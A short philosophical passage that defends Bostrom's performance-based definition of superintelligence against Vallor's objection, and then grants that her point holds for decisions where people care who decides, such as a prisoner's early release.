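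Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is based on performance, so it is open to this objection. But there is a good defence of it, which is that it helps to predict what a machine could do. A machine without feelings could still design a drug or break into a bank. The definition also need not belittle people, since nobody thinks less of human beings because a crane has superhuman strength. Some of Vallor's description of AI is also out of date. She wrote in 2024 that these tools answer the questions people choose to ask, but AI agents now work on long projects by themselves.

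Her objection is much stronger against the claim that a machine should decide for us because it performs better. For some decisions, people care who decides as well as how accurate the decision is. A patient may want the most reliable diagnosis, whether or not the machine that provides it feels anything. But a prisoner asking for early release might reasonably want an answer from someone who knows what it is like to lose ten years of a life.
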